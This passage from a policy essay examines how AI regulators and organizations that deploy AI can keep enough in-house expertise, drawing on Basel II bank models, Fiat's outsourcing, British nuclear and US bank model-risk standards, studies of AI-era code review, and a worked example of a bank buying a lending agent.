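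Finally, a debate may never reach the question that matters. Each debater gains by raising points that hurt its opponent more than itself, and has no such reason to mention a problem that undermines both sides equally. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that the available evidence can't settle the question. This helps if one of the debaters makes that argument. But if two models spend ten rounds on whether the developer in the earlier pathogen example scored its test correctly, the judge may have to ask whether it was the right test.

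## What a regulator needs to keep inside

A regulator judges work that it did not commission, done by a company that wants approval, and then has to act on its judgment in public. It can get help with much of this from laboratories that run tests, consultants who read documents, and AI models that search logs. But the regulator answers for the decision, and it can't do that if nobody on its staff understands the reasons for it.

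### The work that has to stay

Outsiders can contribute to each of the six functions below, but the regulator needs people of its own who can do the central part.

| Function | Expertise and tools needed in-house | What outsiders can supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specify what evidence a developer must provide | People who know the hazard, such as biologists or security engineers, and people who know how tests of AI models go wrong | Draft standards and comments on them |
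| Read and challenge a developer's safety claims | The same people, a statistician, and enough time to read | Second opinions, searches of long documents |
| Run or repeat some tests | Engineers, computing power, and access to the model | Testing software, extra staff at busy times |
| Judge outside evaluators | Staff who have run evaluations themselves | Most of the routine testing |
| Notice new risks | People with varied backgrounds who have time to follow research and incidents | Warnings from researchers and other agencies |
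| Defend a decision in court | Lawyers who can follow the evidence, and technical staff who can explain it | Expert witnesses |

A regulator can easily, without realizing it, let a developer decide what evidence to provide. If it asks the developer to show that a model is safe, the developer chooses the tests and therefore which questions they answer. Making a narrower request requires knowledge of the subject. In the earlier pathogen example, a biologist could name the steps where amateurs usually get stuck and ask for tests of those.

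A regulator can keep a developer honest about test results without repeating every test. Suppose a developer reports 50 results and five of them are false. If the regulator reruns 10 of the 50 tests, chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of catching at least one false result. Rerunning 20 raises the chance to 93%. However, rerunning tests doesn't show whether the developer chose them well.

Repeating tests also trains the staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises public AI institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves. Staff who have seen a test fail for a trivial reason will probably ask a contractor better questions.

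It is hard to hire a contractor to notice new risks, because the contract has to say what to look for. Defending a decision may be hardest for a regulator that has delegated everything else. A developer that loses a lot of money over a delayed release may sue, and it will bring its own experts. In the United States, a court can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency can't adequately explain it. If only a contractor knows why a test result was alarming, the agency depends on that contractor to explain the agency's decision.

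### How much a public body should do itself

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, in areas such as aviation, radio equipment, medical software and company accounts. They divided an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain, and third parties could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Even there, the regulator keeps one of the six functions, and to judge auditors it must know what a good audit looks like.

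For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could review a company's management and security, and could run tests that need only the model's outputs. These recommendations are based on how other industries divide such work. The study didn't measure which arrangements work best, and some may exist more for historical reasons than because they were well designed.

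The same study estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Stein and colleagues call this a rough first approximation. One reason for caution is that the estimate depends partly on the size of the industry, which doesn't necessarily correspond to the number of audits. Headcount is also a poor measure of capability, because a regulator could hire hundreds of people, none of whom can rerun a test.

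Hiring the right staff is difficult because AI companies pay much more. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggests that governments unwilling to match those salaries can offer talented people public service and real authority over decisions. If that is right, a regulator that delegates all its interesting decisions will find it harder to recruit.

### Gene therapy and self-driving vehicles

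Other regulators have already had to keep up with fast-moving technologies. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study by Ann Keller and colleagues in a series from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, examines whether public agencies use the strategies that help firms build absorptive capacity. It compares regulators of gene therapies, including CRISPR-based ones, with regulators of connected and autonomous vehicles. Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, had already applied the concept to two English public agencies, but not to the regulation of fast-moving technologies.

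*The capacity challenge* (2023), a dataset on the same two cases that appears to underlie the study, comes from 33 interviews, 19 about gene editing and 14 about vehicles. The interviewees included regulators, company leaders, scientists, consultants and lawyers. The researchers found them through directories, committee rosters and LinkedIn, and then through other interviewees' suggestions. Most interviews lasted about an hour and covered how people expected the technology to develop, what risks they saw, and what they wanted from regulation.

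Agencies that had the budget invested in similar ways to firms. Many that lacked money or had trouble recruiting found other ways to strengthen their technical capacity. Agencies sometimes preferred these alternatives even when they could have built capacity in-house, because that would have taken too long.

*Regulatory Capacity* describes two strategies, "convening" and "seeding," that set public agencies apart from firms. In both, an agency spends its own resources to help outsiders take in, translate and use new knowledge, which the study describes as treating absorptive capacity as a public good. A firm usually has little reason to educate its rivals, but a regulator may gain from educating applicants, since they are then likely to submit better evidence. An AI regulator might, for instance, bring developers and academics together to work out how to test for a new risk, or support early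 research on the question. Its own staff would still have to recognize which results were useful.

The two cases differ in ways that matter for AI. A company must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new gene therapy in people, so the evidence comes to the agency, and CRISPR treatments fitted the existing procedure. Gene therapies are still difficult to judge, because their benefits can fade and harms may appear years later. *Public Sector Technical Capacity* (Keller and Taymor, 2019) found that the FDA had stayed visible in the scientific communities developing CRISPR, and that its earlier work on gene therapies had prepared it adequately for the new ones. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict this. But Keller and Taymor chose the FDA as a likely "best-case" scenario, because it has unusually strong support from Congress.

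Autonomous vehicles fit poorly into the existing regulatory system. In the United States, a federal agency sets vehicle safety standards, while the states license drivers. When software does the driving, questions about the driver are also questions about the vehicle, and each regulator may have only part of the knowledge needed to answer them. General-purpose AI models may create the same problem on a larger scale, since one model can give medical advice, write software and trade shares.

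*The capacity challenge* reports that in many cases regulators did not lag behind their private-sector counterparts in understanding the technology. This finding is encouraging, but it comes from interviews with the regulators themselves and with people whose companies benefit when the agency's approval carries weight. Nobody tested whether the staff could tell a sound application from a flawed one. The transcripts in the public archive date from 2018 to 2020, so they can't show what these agencies can do now.

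Borrowing expertise has costs too. von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, reviews the usual methods:

- Advisory panels are quick and cheap to set up, but industry can dominate them. The EU's expert group on AI guidelines had four ethicists among its 52 members, and its final text left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and on the surveillance of citizens.
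- In a secondment, a specialist from a company works for the regulator for a limited time. The regulator gains real expertise, but the specialist may return to the industry.
- In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under supervision with relaxed rules. Regulators learn from direct experience, but running a sandbox often costs six-figure sums, and what they learn may not stay in the agency after the program ends.

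von Knebel concludes that arrangements like these can increase a regulator's dependence on outsiders if they provide expertise without building any inside. A regulator could reduce that risk by having a permanent employee work alongside each borrowed specialist, though it would need enough permanent employees to do so.

### When regulators approved banks' own models

Bank regulation provides harder evidence about what happens when regulators judge models built by the companies they regulate. Banks have to fund part of their lending with their own capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The required amount is

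$$\text{capital}=8\%\times\text{risk weight}\times\text{loan}$$

Under the first international Basel agreement, from 1988, each broad category of loan had a fixed risk weight. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models. A bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula converted the estimate into a risk weight. If a lower estimate cut the weight on a €10 million loan from 100% to 50%, the bank would need €400,000 of capital for it instead of €800,000.

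Before approving one of these models, German supervisors required the bank to show that it had used the model for its own lending decisions for at least three years and that the model neither over- nor underpredicted defaults. They also audited banks on site and delayed approval until they felt comfortable with a model. But the task was huge, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

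*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) uses the German central bank's register of large loans to examine how the approved models had performed. Of 1,603 banks, 45 applied to use their own models. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same banks had some loans where their own estimates determined the capital requirement and others where the estimates did not affect it. The figures below compare the two groups of loans from 2008 to 2012.

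| | Estimates did not affect capital | Estimates determined capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.7% | 8.9% |

The estimates were too low every year where they affected capital, but where they had no effect on it, they were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The Basel Committee intended part of the fall in risk weights, since it had set the formula to reward banks for adopting models, but it did not intend banks to underestimate defaults.

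The two groups of loans could have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of these banks, one using an approved model and another still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default. The bank whose capital requirement depended on its estimate tended to report a lower chance. It also tended to charge the company more interest, which suggests that it knew about the risk.

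Higher interest could also mean that a bank had more market power in the kinds of lending it moved first. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* checked this using the shape of the formula, under which a small reduction in the risk estimate benefits a bank most when the borrower already looks safe. The understatement was also largest for those borrowers, which is hard to explain by market power alone. The published version (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) also reports that banks with more to gain understated risk more.

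Supervisors might have missed this partly because a single model rarely provides enough evidence. Suppose a model covers 500 borrowers and predicts that 1.8% of them will default in a year, when the true chance is 2.5%. The model predicts 9 defaults, and on average 12 or 13 will occur. But chance alone shifts the number by about 3 from year to year, so a supervisor can't distinguish a biased model from bad luck. With 50,000 borrowers, the model predicts 900 defaults and about 1,250 occur, while chance shifts the number by only about 30. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the bias harder to detect in both cases.

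Detecting the bias therefore took data from many banks, which the central bank had because banks were required to report their estimates to its register from 2008. An analyst could have compared two banks' estimates for the same borrower without waiting for anyone to default. The pattern is easier to find with several years of data and some idea of what to look for, and supervisors may have had other reasons not to act. But a lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. A few statisticians free to compare banks might have found more than many more examiners who each reviewed one model.

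Behn and colleagues recommend simpler rules instead, because they doubt that regulators can keep up with growing complexity by adding staff. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed that large banks stop using internal models for credit and operational risk. A fixed risk weight takes little expertise to enforce, but it treats safe and risky companies alike, the problem Basel II was supposed to solve.

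An AI regulator is in a similar position whenever approval depends on a developer's own evaluation. Results the developer produced before anything depended on them may be more reliable than those it produced for the regulator. Its claims to customers and investors can also be informative, much as interest rates indicated what the banks really believed. If a company advertises a model as an expert biologist but tells the regulator that the model is weak in biology, the regulator should ask why the two claims differ.

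Banking is the easier case, however, because some borrowers default every year, which eventually shows whether a bank's model is accurate. The Basel rules also raise a bank's capital requirement as its model underpredicts daily trading losses more often. An AI regulator could perhaps do something similar for frequent, minor incidents, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Continuous supervision or lighter rules

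Wills nevertheless argues that governments should supervise leading AI developers roughly as they supervise banks. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings, and interview employees at any level. At first they might only give informal advice and spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

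The proposal has two advantages for a regulator that is short of expertise. Supervisors would learn about new capabilities before the public did, including those of models that a company uses only internally. They would also build knowledge of each company, which new hires and consultants usually lack. But this supervision takes many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At the same rate, five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people, not counting specialists who worked across all five.

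The German evidence can support either side of this debate. A company can prepare for a fixed formula more easily than for a supervisor who may ask about anything. But the German banks still understated their risks, even though supervisors had on-site audits and could refuse approval.

People who favor lighter regulation often cite the same shortage of expertise. If a regulator can't judge complicated evidence, it may do better with a rule simple enough to enforce. For example, a rule could require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time, or to keep a model's files in a facility that meets a published security standard. Checking compliance with either rule takes far less skill than judging whether a model might deceive its users. Choosing the right rule is difficult, because a simple rule about the wrong thing gives little protection, and a fast-moving technology can make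 a good rule obsolete.

Liability also reduces the regulator's need for expertise. A developer usually knows more about its system than any official. If it has to pay for the harm the system causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge, and the government doesn't need to acquire it first. This works best when victims can trace the harm to its source and the company can afford to pay, so it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Wills doubts that liability can deal with risks to society as a whole. Courts also need expert help to decide whether a developer was careless, but only in the cases that reach them.

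Private auditors can hire faster and pay more than a government, and they can serve several regulators at once. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, so someone still has to check the auditors' work.

Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks even when the regulator is expert. Officials with broad discretion can make arbitrary decisions, and companies may not know what the law requires. Cautious supervisors could delay useful products. The confidential information they hold would make them a target for hackers, and politicians might keep adding to their duties until the most serious risks no longer got enough attention.

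The two sides agree more about expertise than about powers. *Radical Optionality* proposes avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The idea of lockout supports building capacity first, because a government that waits for a crisis before hiring anyone may be unable to catch up. John Nay and Troy Paredes, writing in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, want regulators to give businesses more flexibility and agencies to employ more computer scientists and AI engineers. Both work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and they expect technologists to make agencies more comfortable with changing rules that stand in AI's way, whereas a supporter of supervision might hire the same engineers in the hope that they find more reasons to object.

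The size of the technical staff depends on the regulator's powers as well as on the technology. A regulator that enforces reporting deadlines can manage with a small staff, while one that decides whether a model may be released needs most of the expertise in the table above. The choice between them depends on how bad and how reversible the possible harm is, and on whether the government can hire and keep good people. If it can't, giving the regulator wide discretion may be worse than giving it a crude rule to enforce.

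### The risk of capture

Close contact with companies can also make a regulator less willing to act against them. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Von Knebel distinguishes three kinds of capture, and in-house expertise affects each differently.

Information capture happens when companies overwhelm the regulator with complicated material or select what it sees. In-house expertise defends against this directly, because staff who know the field can ask for what is missing and get evidence elsewhere. Material capture works through money and jobs, and expertise could make it worse, because AI companies most want to hire the people who understand AI best. In cultural capture, officials come to identify with the industry, defer to its high-status figures, or feel loyal to people they work with every day. An AI engineer who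 studied and worked with a developer's staff may be especially prone to this.

The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Some studies that von Knebel reviews found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows competence. That gives officials a reason to learn the field and do the job well. But there is evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs favored the industry more in their last year in office. Barring officials from industry jobs for a few years after they leave might prevent this, but it would make the regulator a less attractive employer.

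Funding can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees, even if nobody changes jobs. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work. According to von Knebel, this funding has coincided with faster approvals and more withdrawals of drugs for safety reasons, though that doesn't prove the fees caused either. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for AI audits partly through industry fees, so the question of dependence will matter for AI too. Too little funding also makes a regulator rely more on companies for information and staff.

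Bank and nuclear regulators have developed several safeguards. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, do some of the usual on-site work elsewhere, have another organization review their judgments, or assign someone to argue against the prevailing view. Some of these measures reduce the expertise that supervision is meant to build. A supervisor who has just learned how one developer trains and tests its models has to start again at another, where the methods may be quite different.

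This drawback is smaller in horizontal examinations, in which one team studies the same issue at several companies. The team spends less time with each company, so it has less opportunity to become loyal to any of them, and it becomes expert in the issue. It can also make side-by-side comparisons like those that exposed the German banks' models. An AI regulator could, for example, have one team check how every developer tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and keep a smaller group of supervisors who know each company well enough to tell that team where to look.

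## What an organization that deploys AI needs to keep inside

A hospital, bank or software company that buys an AI system can watch it do real work every day, which a regulator usually can't. But it often knows little about how the vendor built the system, and it also has a business to run. It could save money by relying on the vendor's expertise as well as its product. For decades, manufacturers of complicated machines have had to decide how much to rely on their suppliers' expertise, and some have kept much more knowledge in-house than their own production seems to require.

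### Why firms know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers bought the control systems for their engines from suppliers but kept the knowledge needed to integrate them. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, concluded from this case that outsourcing production and outsourcing knowledge are separate decisions. Prencipe (2000) argued that engine makers must understand in detail how a bought component works inside to specify, assess and test it and fit it into the engine.

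Brusoni and colleagues identified two conditions that make this extra knowledge necessary. One is that a product's technologies develop at different speeds. Digital electronics, for example, advanced quickly, so an engine maker had to judge when a new controller was worth adopting and what else would have to change with it. The other is that parts of the product affect each other in ways that nobody can predict from their specifications. A supplier that knows only its own part is unlikely to notice such an effect.

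A firm that builds its work around a purchased AI model probably meets both conditions. The vendor may replace the model several times a year, while the firm's databases and procedures change much more slowly. Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarize claims, and a new version writes shorter summaries. Most readers prefer them, but the new summaries leave out dates that another program needs to detect duplicate claims. The vendor doesn't know that program exists, and the people who maintain it may not know that the model has changed.

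Standard interfaces between parts don't solve this problem. *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001), a study of aircraft engines and chemical plants, argues that dividing a product into modules does not by itself coordinate what the firms involved know. A firm usually reaches a vendor's AI model through a fixed software interface, which can stay the same when the vendor changes the model. Nothing visibly breaks, even if the model's answers are different.

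The chemical industry shows when a firm can keep less engineering expertise in-house. From the mid-1980s, large chemical companies cut their engineering departments and outsourced more of the work to specialists. For *Authority in the Age of Modularity*, Brusoni (2003) interviewed four industry experts and engineers from 14 companies about the reasons. Most cited the advantages of specialization and said the technology was mature enough that companies could outsource without losing much safety or performance. AI is far from mature in this sense. Brusoni argues that even in chemicals, someone needed broad knowledge to coordinate the specialists.

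These studies don't show how much extra knowledge is enough. An engine maker has more reason to be careful than most buyers of AI. A company that uses a model to draft advertisements, and has an employee read each one, may need very little extra knowledge.

### What Fiat could no longer specify

Carmakers provide evidence of what happens when a firm keeps too little expertise in-house. Takeishi (2001) studied how they work with suppliers on new cars. *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) reports Takeishi's finding that outsourced development can fail even when a carmaker manages its suppliers well, if the carmaker lacks knowledge of the specific component. Takeishi also pointed out that a company that outsources a task loses the chance to learn from it.

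Zirpoli and Becker followed Fiat for 15 years. By the end of the 1990s, suppliers engineered up to 85% of the value of the components in its new models. Fiat still designed engines, sheet metal, chassis and suspensions, but for a part such as the dashboard it employed only engineers who dealt with the supplier. These engineers gradually lost the knowledge they needed to say what they wanted, so they gave suppliers vague specifications, which led to slow and expensive redesigns. One manager said in 2006 that "you cannot integrate components performances you know very little about."

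Fiat came close to bankruptcy in 2004 and couldn't afford to bring all this work back in-house, so it began to alternate between two kinds of project. In a "template" project, its own engineers studied the key components and how they affected the rest of the car. In a "derivative" project, suppliers again did most of the engineering, based on what Fiat's engineers had learned. Zirpoli and Becker credit this arrangement with much of the improvement in Fiat's product development. But their evidence comes largely from interviews, and Fiat had other problems at the time, including a shrinking range of cars, so it is hard to say how much losing the knowledge hurt Fiat.

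An organization that deploys AI could do something similar. Its own staff might set up and test the model for one important use, investigate every failure, and then let the vendor handle several similar uses. But what they learn may be out of date after a few model releases, so the organization would probably have to repeat the exercise more often than a carmaker does. Otherwise, its staff may be able to manage the contract but not tell whether the vendor's product works. Weigelt's research on banks is also relevant to this risk.

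### Two working standards

In British nuclear regulation, a company that runs a nuclear site has to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that it knows enough to specify, supervise and judge the work it buys. Under guidance that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the company must recognize when it needs work done, say exactly what it needs, set suitable standards, control the work, and evaluate the result before accepting it. Fiat's dashboard engineers could still supervise a supplier, but they would not have met this standard because they could no longer specify what they needed.

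ONR expects the company to name the posts that carry out this role and to show that the people in them are competent and have done the work. It also expects a "design authority," a group that understands the whole plant's design and why it is safe, and keeps this understanding for as long as the plant exists. If an outside vendor designed the plant, the company needs a plan for getting that knowledge from the vendor. The equivalent for a purchased AI agent would be someone who knows how the model, its instructions, its data and its permissions fit together.

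The people who do this should be direct employees where possible, but ONR makes an exception for contractors who go through the company's training and work under its rules. These embedded contractors can act as the intelligent customer. Using them makes it easier to find scarce specialists, but the company's capability then depends partly on another firm's willingness to keep supplying them. ONR therefore asks inspectors to consider whether the balance is justified. According to the guide, poor decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses. Its examples include problems in building the reactors at Flamanville and Olkiluoto, and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

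US bank regulators have a related standard for the statistical models that banks use to price loans or estimate risk. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, was the usual reference until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The revision retains the idea of "effective challenge," which means that objective experts examine a model critically and get its problems fixed. They need three things:

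- enough expertise to criticize the model,
- enough independence to stay objective,
- enough standing in the organization to bring about changes.

Standing is easy to overlook. An excellent statistician at a bank does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to answer their objections.

The guidance applies the same principles to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep the code, data or method secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design and the data behind it, and check how well it performs over time. Outside experts can do the validation if the bank oversees them. The bank's own expert usually can't make the vendor change anything, so standing here means having the power to limit how the bank uses the model, or to stop using it.

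However, the revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." By Brusoni and colleagues' argument, a buyer needs to know more when technology changes rapidly, so the exclusion leaves a gap where knowledge matters most. Banks are expected to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that wants effective challenge for an AI agent can still apply the three requirements.

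### Review when output doubles

Both standards assume that qualified people have time to examine the work. Software companies are a good place to study what happens when AI increases the amount of work, because they keep detailed records of who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, ten months after the order, AI wrote about 90% of the changes and the company had roughly reached its target.

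| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew even faster, by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by half. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. Human reviewers did more work in total, commenting on roughly 65 of the 310, compared with 39 of the original 100. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

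The share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is somewhat reassuring, but they also warn that reverts don't capture many defects, incidents and maintainability problems. The company also reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so if reviewers understood less of the code, they might notice fewer errors, and the revert rate could stay flat or even fall.

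The figures also don't prove that understanding declined, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Changes written by AI received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving them without scrutiny.

Open-source projects show a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organizations involved in AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detected AI use, so reviewers seem to have become less attentive in general. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*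 (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, received no review.

Developers' own accounts are closer to evidence about understanding. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Of those asked, 47% said they reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted to more often than before AI, while 19% said this happened less often. Similarly, 49% reported more cases in which developers couldn't explain their own changes, and 26% reported fewer. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team discovered only after accepting the fix.

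Most respondents who used AI for reviewing said it improved the quality and speed of their reviews. But those who used it were no less likely to struggle with the volume than those who didn't. The survey can't establish cause, since overloaded developers may be more likely to turn to AI reviewers.

### What reviewers miss

To measure how many defects get past reviewers, researchers have to know where the defects are. They can trace known bugs back to the changes that caused them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did this and found mostly no significant difference between AI agents and people in how often their changes introduced bugs. This is better evidence about quality than revert rates, but it counts only bugs that someone found and fixed.

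A planted-fault test avoids this limit by putting known faults into the material and counting how many the reviewer finds. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Developers who started from a review written by GPT-4 concentrated on the places it mentioned, and found more low-severity issues than those working alone but no more high-severity ones. Even with a list of every planted issue, developers saved no time, because they still had to check each item against the code. Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, but a person who checks only the places an AI flags will still miss the faults it overlooked.

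Newer tests of AI reviewers suggest that an organization needs people who know the field its software is used in. In small experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as mishandled leap years. On bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different concern, about sorting, and declared the function correct.

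An AI reviewer's comments can also be more useful than its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong code changes. Of the reviews that passed a wrong change, 163 contained a specific concern about how the code worked and 106 contained no concerns. The model may have passed a change despite its concern because it thought the issue didn't require the behavior in question. A company that looks only at whether the AI passed a change would miss these warnings, but using them requires someone who knows what the software is supposed to do.

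*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop relying on human reviewers. It says that people reading code on a screen are badly placed to catch AI's errors, and that human review delays delivery without giving real assurance. The figures from He and colleagues support the point about delay, and silent approvals may well catch little. But if AI reviewers do worst on bugs that depend on knowledge of the business, companies that stop having people read code line by line will have a greater need for someone who can specify correct behavior and test for it. Many developers are already moving in this direction, with 71% in Newman's survey saying that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and purpose.

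None of these studies measured how the share of missed defects changes as the volume of AI-written work increases. A company that wants to know this about its own reviewers would have to test them.

### A bank buys a lending agent

Suppose a mid-sized bank wants to buy an AI agent that prepares applications for personal loans. It should begin by writing down what the agent may do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, propose a standard form for this:

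$$S=(T,\,O,\,A^+,\,A^-,\,C)$$

$T$ is the degree of autonomy, and here an employee approves each material action. $O$ is the setting where the agent may work, such as loans of up to $50,000 to existing customers. $A^+$ lists permitted actions, such as obtaining credit reports and filling in forms, and $A^-$ lists forbidden ones, such as granting a loan. $C$ is the set of controls that keep the agent within these limits. A vendor can't complete this description alone, because the same product is much riskier with access to live customer accounts than in a test environment.

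The bank then has to find people to answer the following questions. One person may fill more than one role, but the validator should be independent of those who chose or run the agent.

| Stage | Question | Who inside the bank answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before purchase | What may the agent do, and what must it never do? | The lending manager accountable for it |
| Before purchase | Does it handle the bank's own past applications correctly? | An experienced loan officer, who settles the right answers, and the validator, who runs the test |
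| Before purchase | What could it reach with the tools and passwords it receives? | A security engineer |
| Before purchase | Will the vendor announce updates, allow delays and provide logs? | A contract lawyer, advised by the engineer |
| In use | Do employees examine what they approve? | The validator |
| In use | Do the agent's errors have anything in common? | The loan officer |
| In use | Who can stop it today, and who would then do the work? | The lending manager |
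| After an update | What has changed in the model, tools, permissions or data? | The engineer |
| After an update | Which tests need repeating, and did any group of applicants do worse? | The validator and the loan officer |
| After an update | Should the bank accept the new version, restrict it or stop using the agent? | The lending manager, with a right for the validator to appeal to the chief risk officer |

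Before signing, the bank should work out how much staff time approvals will take. If the agent handles 400 applications a day and needs five approvals for each, employees have to make 2,000 decisions a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, or roughly ten people working all day. With only three people, each decision gets about 38 seconds. Hsu and colleagues suggest treating a claim of human approval as false if the logs show that people approve actions by reflex. The validator can look for very fast approvals and add a few applications with known errors to see whether anyone objects.

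Updates need the most attention because they can arrive without the bank choosing them. Hsu and colleagues propose sorting changes into those that cancel the earlier approval, those that require some new tests, and those that make no difference. A new model, an extra tool or a password that gives wider access could undermine the bank's earlier findings.

Suppose the vendor releases a new model and truthfully reports that it is more accurate. The bank reruns 1,000 old applications whose correct answers the loan officer has confirmed. The old version made 60 errors and the new one makes 45. But among the 100 self-employed applicants, errors rise from 10 to 25, because the new version reads their business revenue as personal income. The bank would have missed this by looking only at overall accuracy, but the loan officer, who knows that self-employed income is easy to misread, had asked the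 validator to report those applicants separately.

The bank could then keep the old version, if its contract allows that, or restrict the new one to salaried applicants until the vendor fixes the problem. If neither is possible, it has to stop using the agent and have employees prepare applications themselves, which is a reason for some of them to keep practicing that work.

A hospital buying an agent to draft discharge instructions would ask much the same questions, with a physician or pharmacist in place of the loan officer. Its validator might separate out patients with kidney disease, who often need different doses. A smaller hospital or bank that can't fill these roles could begin with a product that only makes suggestions and can't change records. It would still need someone who could recognize a bad suggestion, but would have far fewer permissions and interactions to understand.

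## What happens to expertise when evaluation is bought from outside

A bank or regulator that can't fill all these roles can pay outsiders to evaluate an AI system. The outsiders may do it better, but the buyer may lose knowledge it needs for other decisions. The best measurement of that loss comes from a study of patents.

### How companies lost track of their rivals

A company that applies for a patent has to search earlier patents and products to show that its invention is new. The search also shows who else is working on the same technology. If an outside lawyer does the search, the lawyer gains this knowledge, but usually doesn't know the company's plans well enough to see which rivals matter.

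The company may need that knowledge later. For nine months after the European Patent Office grants a patent, competitors can file an opposition, which is a fairly cheap way to ask the office to cancel it. To oppose a rival's patent well, a company has to notice it in time and know enough about earlier technology to find its weak points.

Reitzig and Wagner (2010), in *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, used records from 1980 to 2001 to test whether European companies filed fewer oppositions when they outsourced more of their patent filing. They adjusted for the number of patents each company applied for, among other things. Their main analysis, which covered 373 companies and 6,154 company-years, implied that a company would file 27% fewer oppositions if it went from filing all its own patents to outsourcing all of them ($e^{-0.312}\approx 0.73$, with a margin of error from about 18% to 35%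 fewer). The analysis mainly compares each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies probably don't explain the result.

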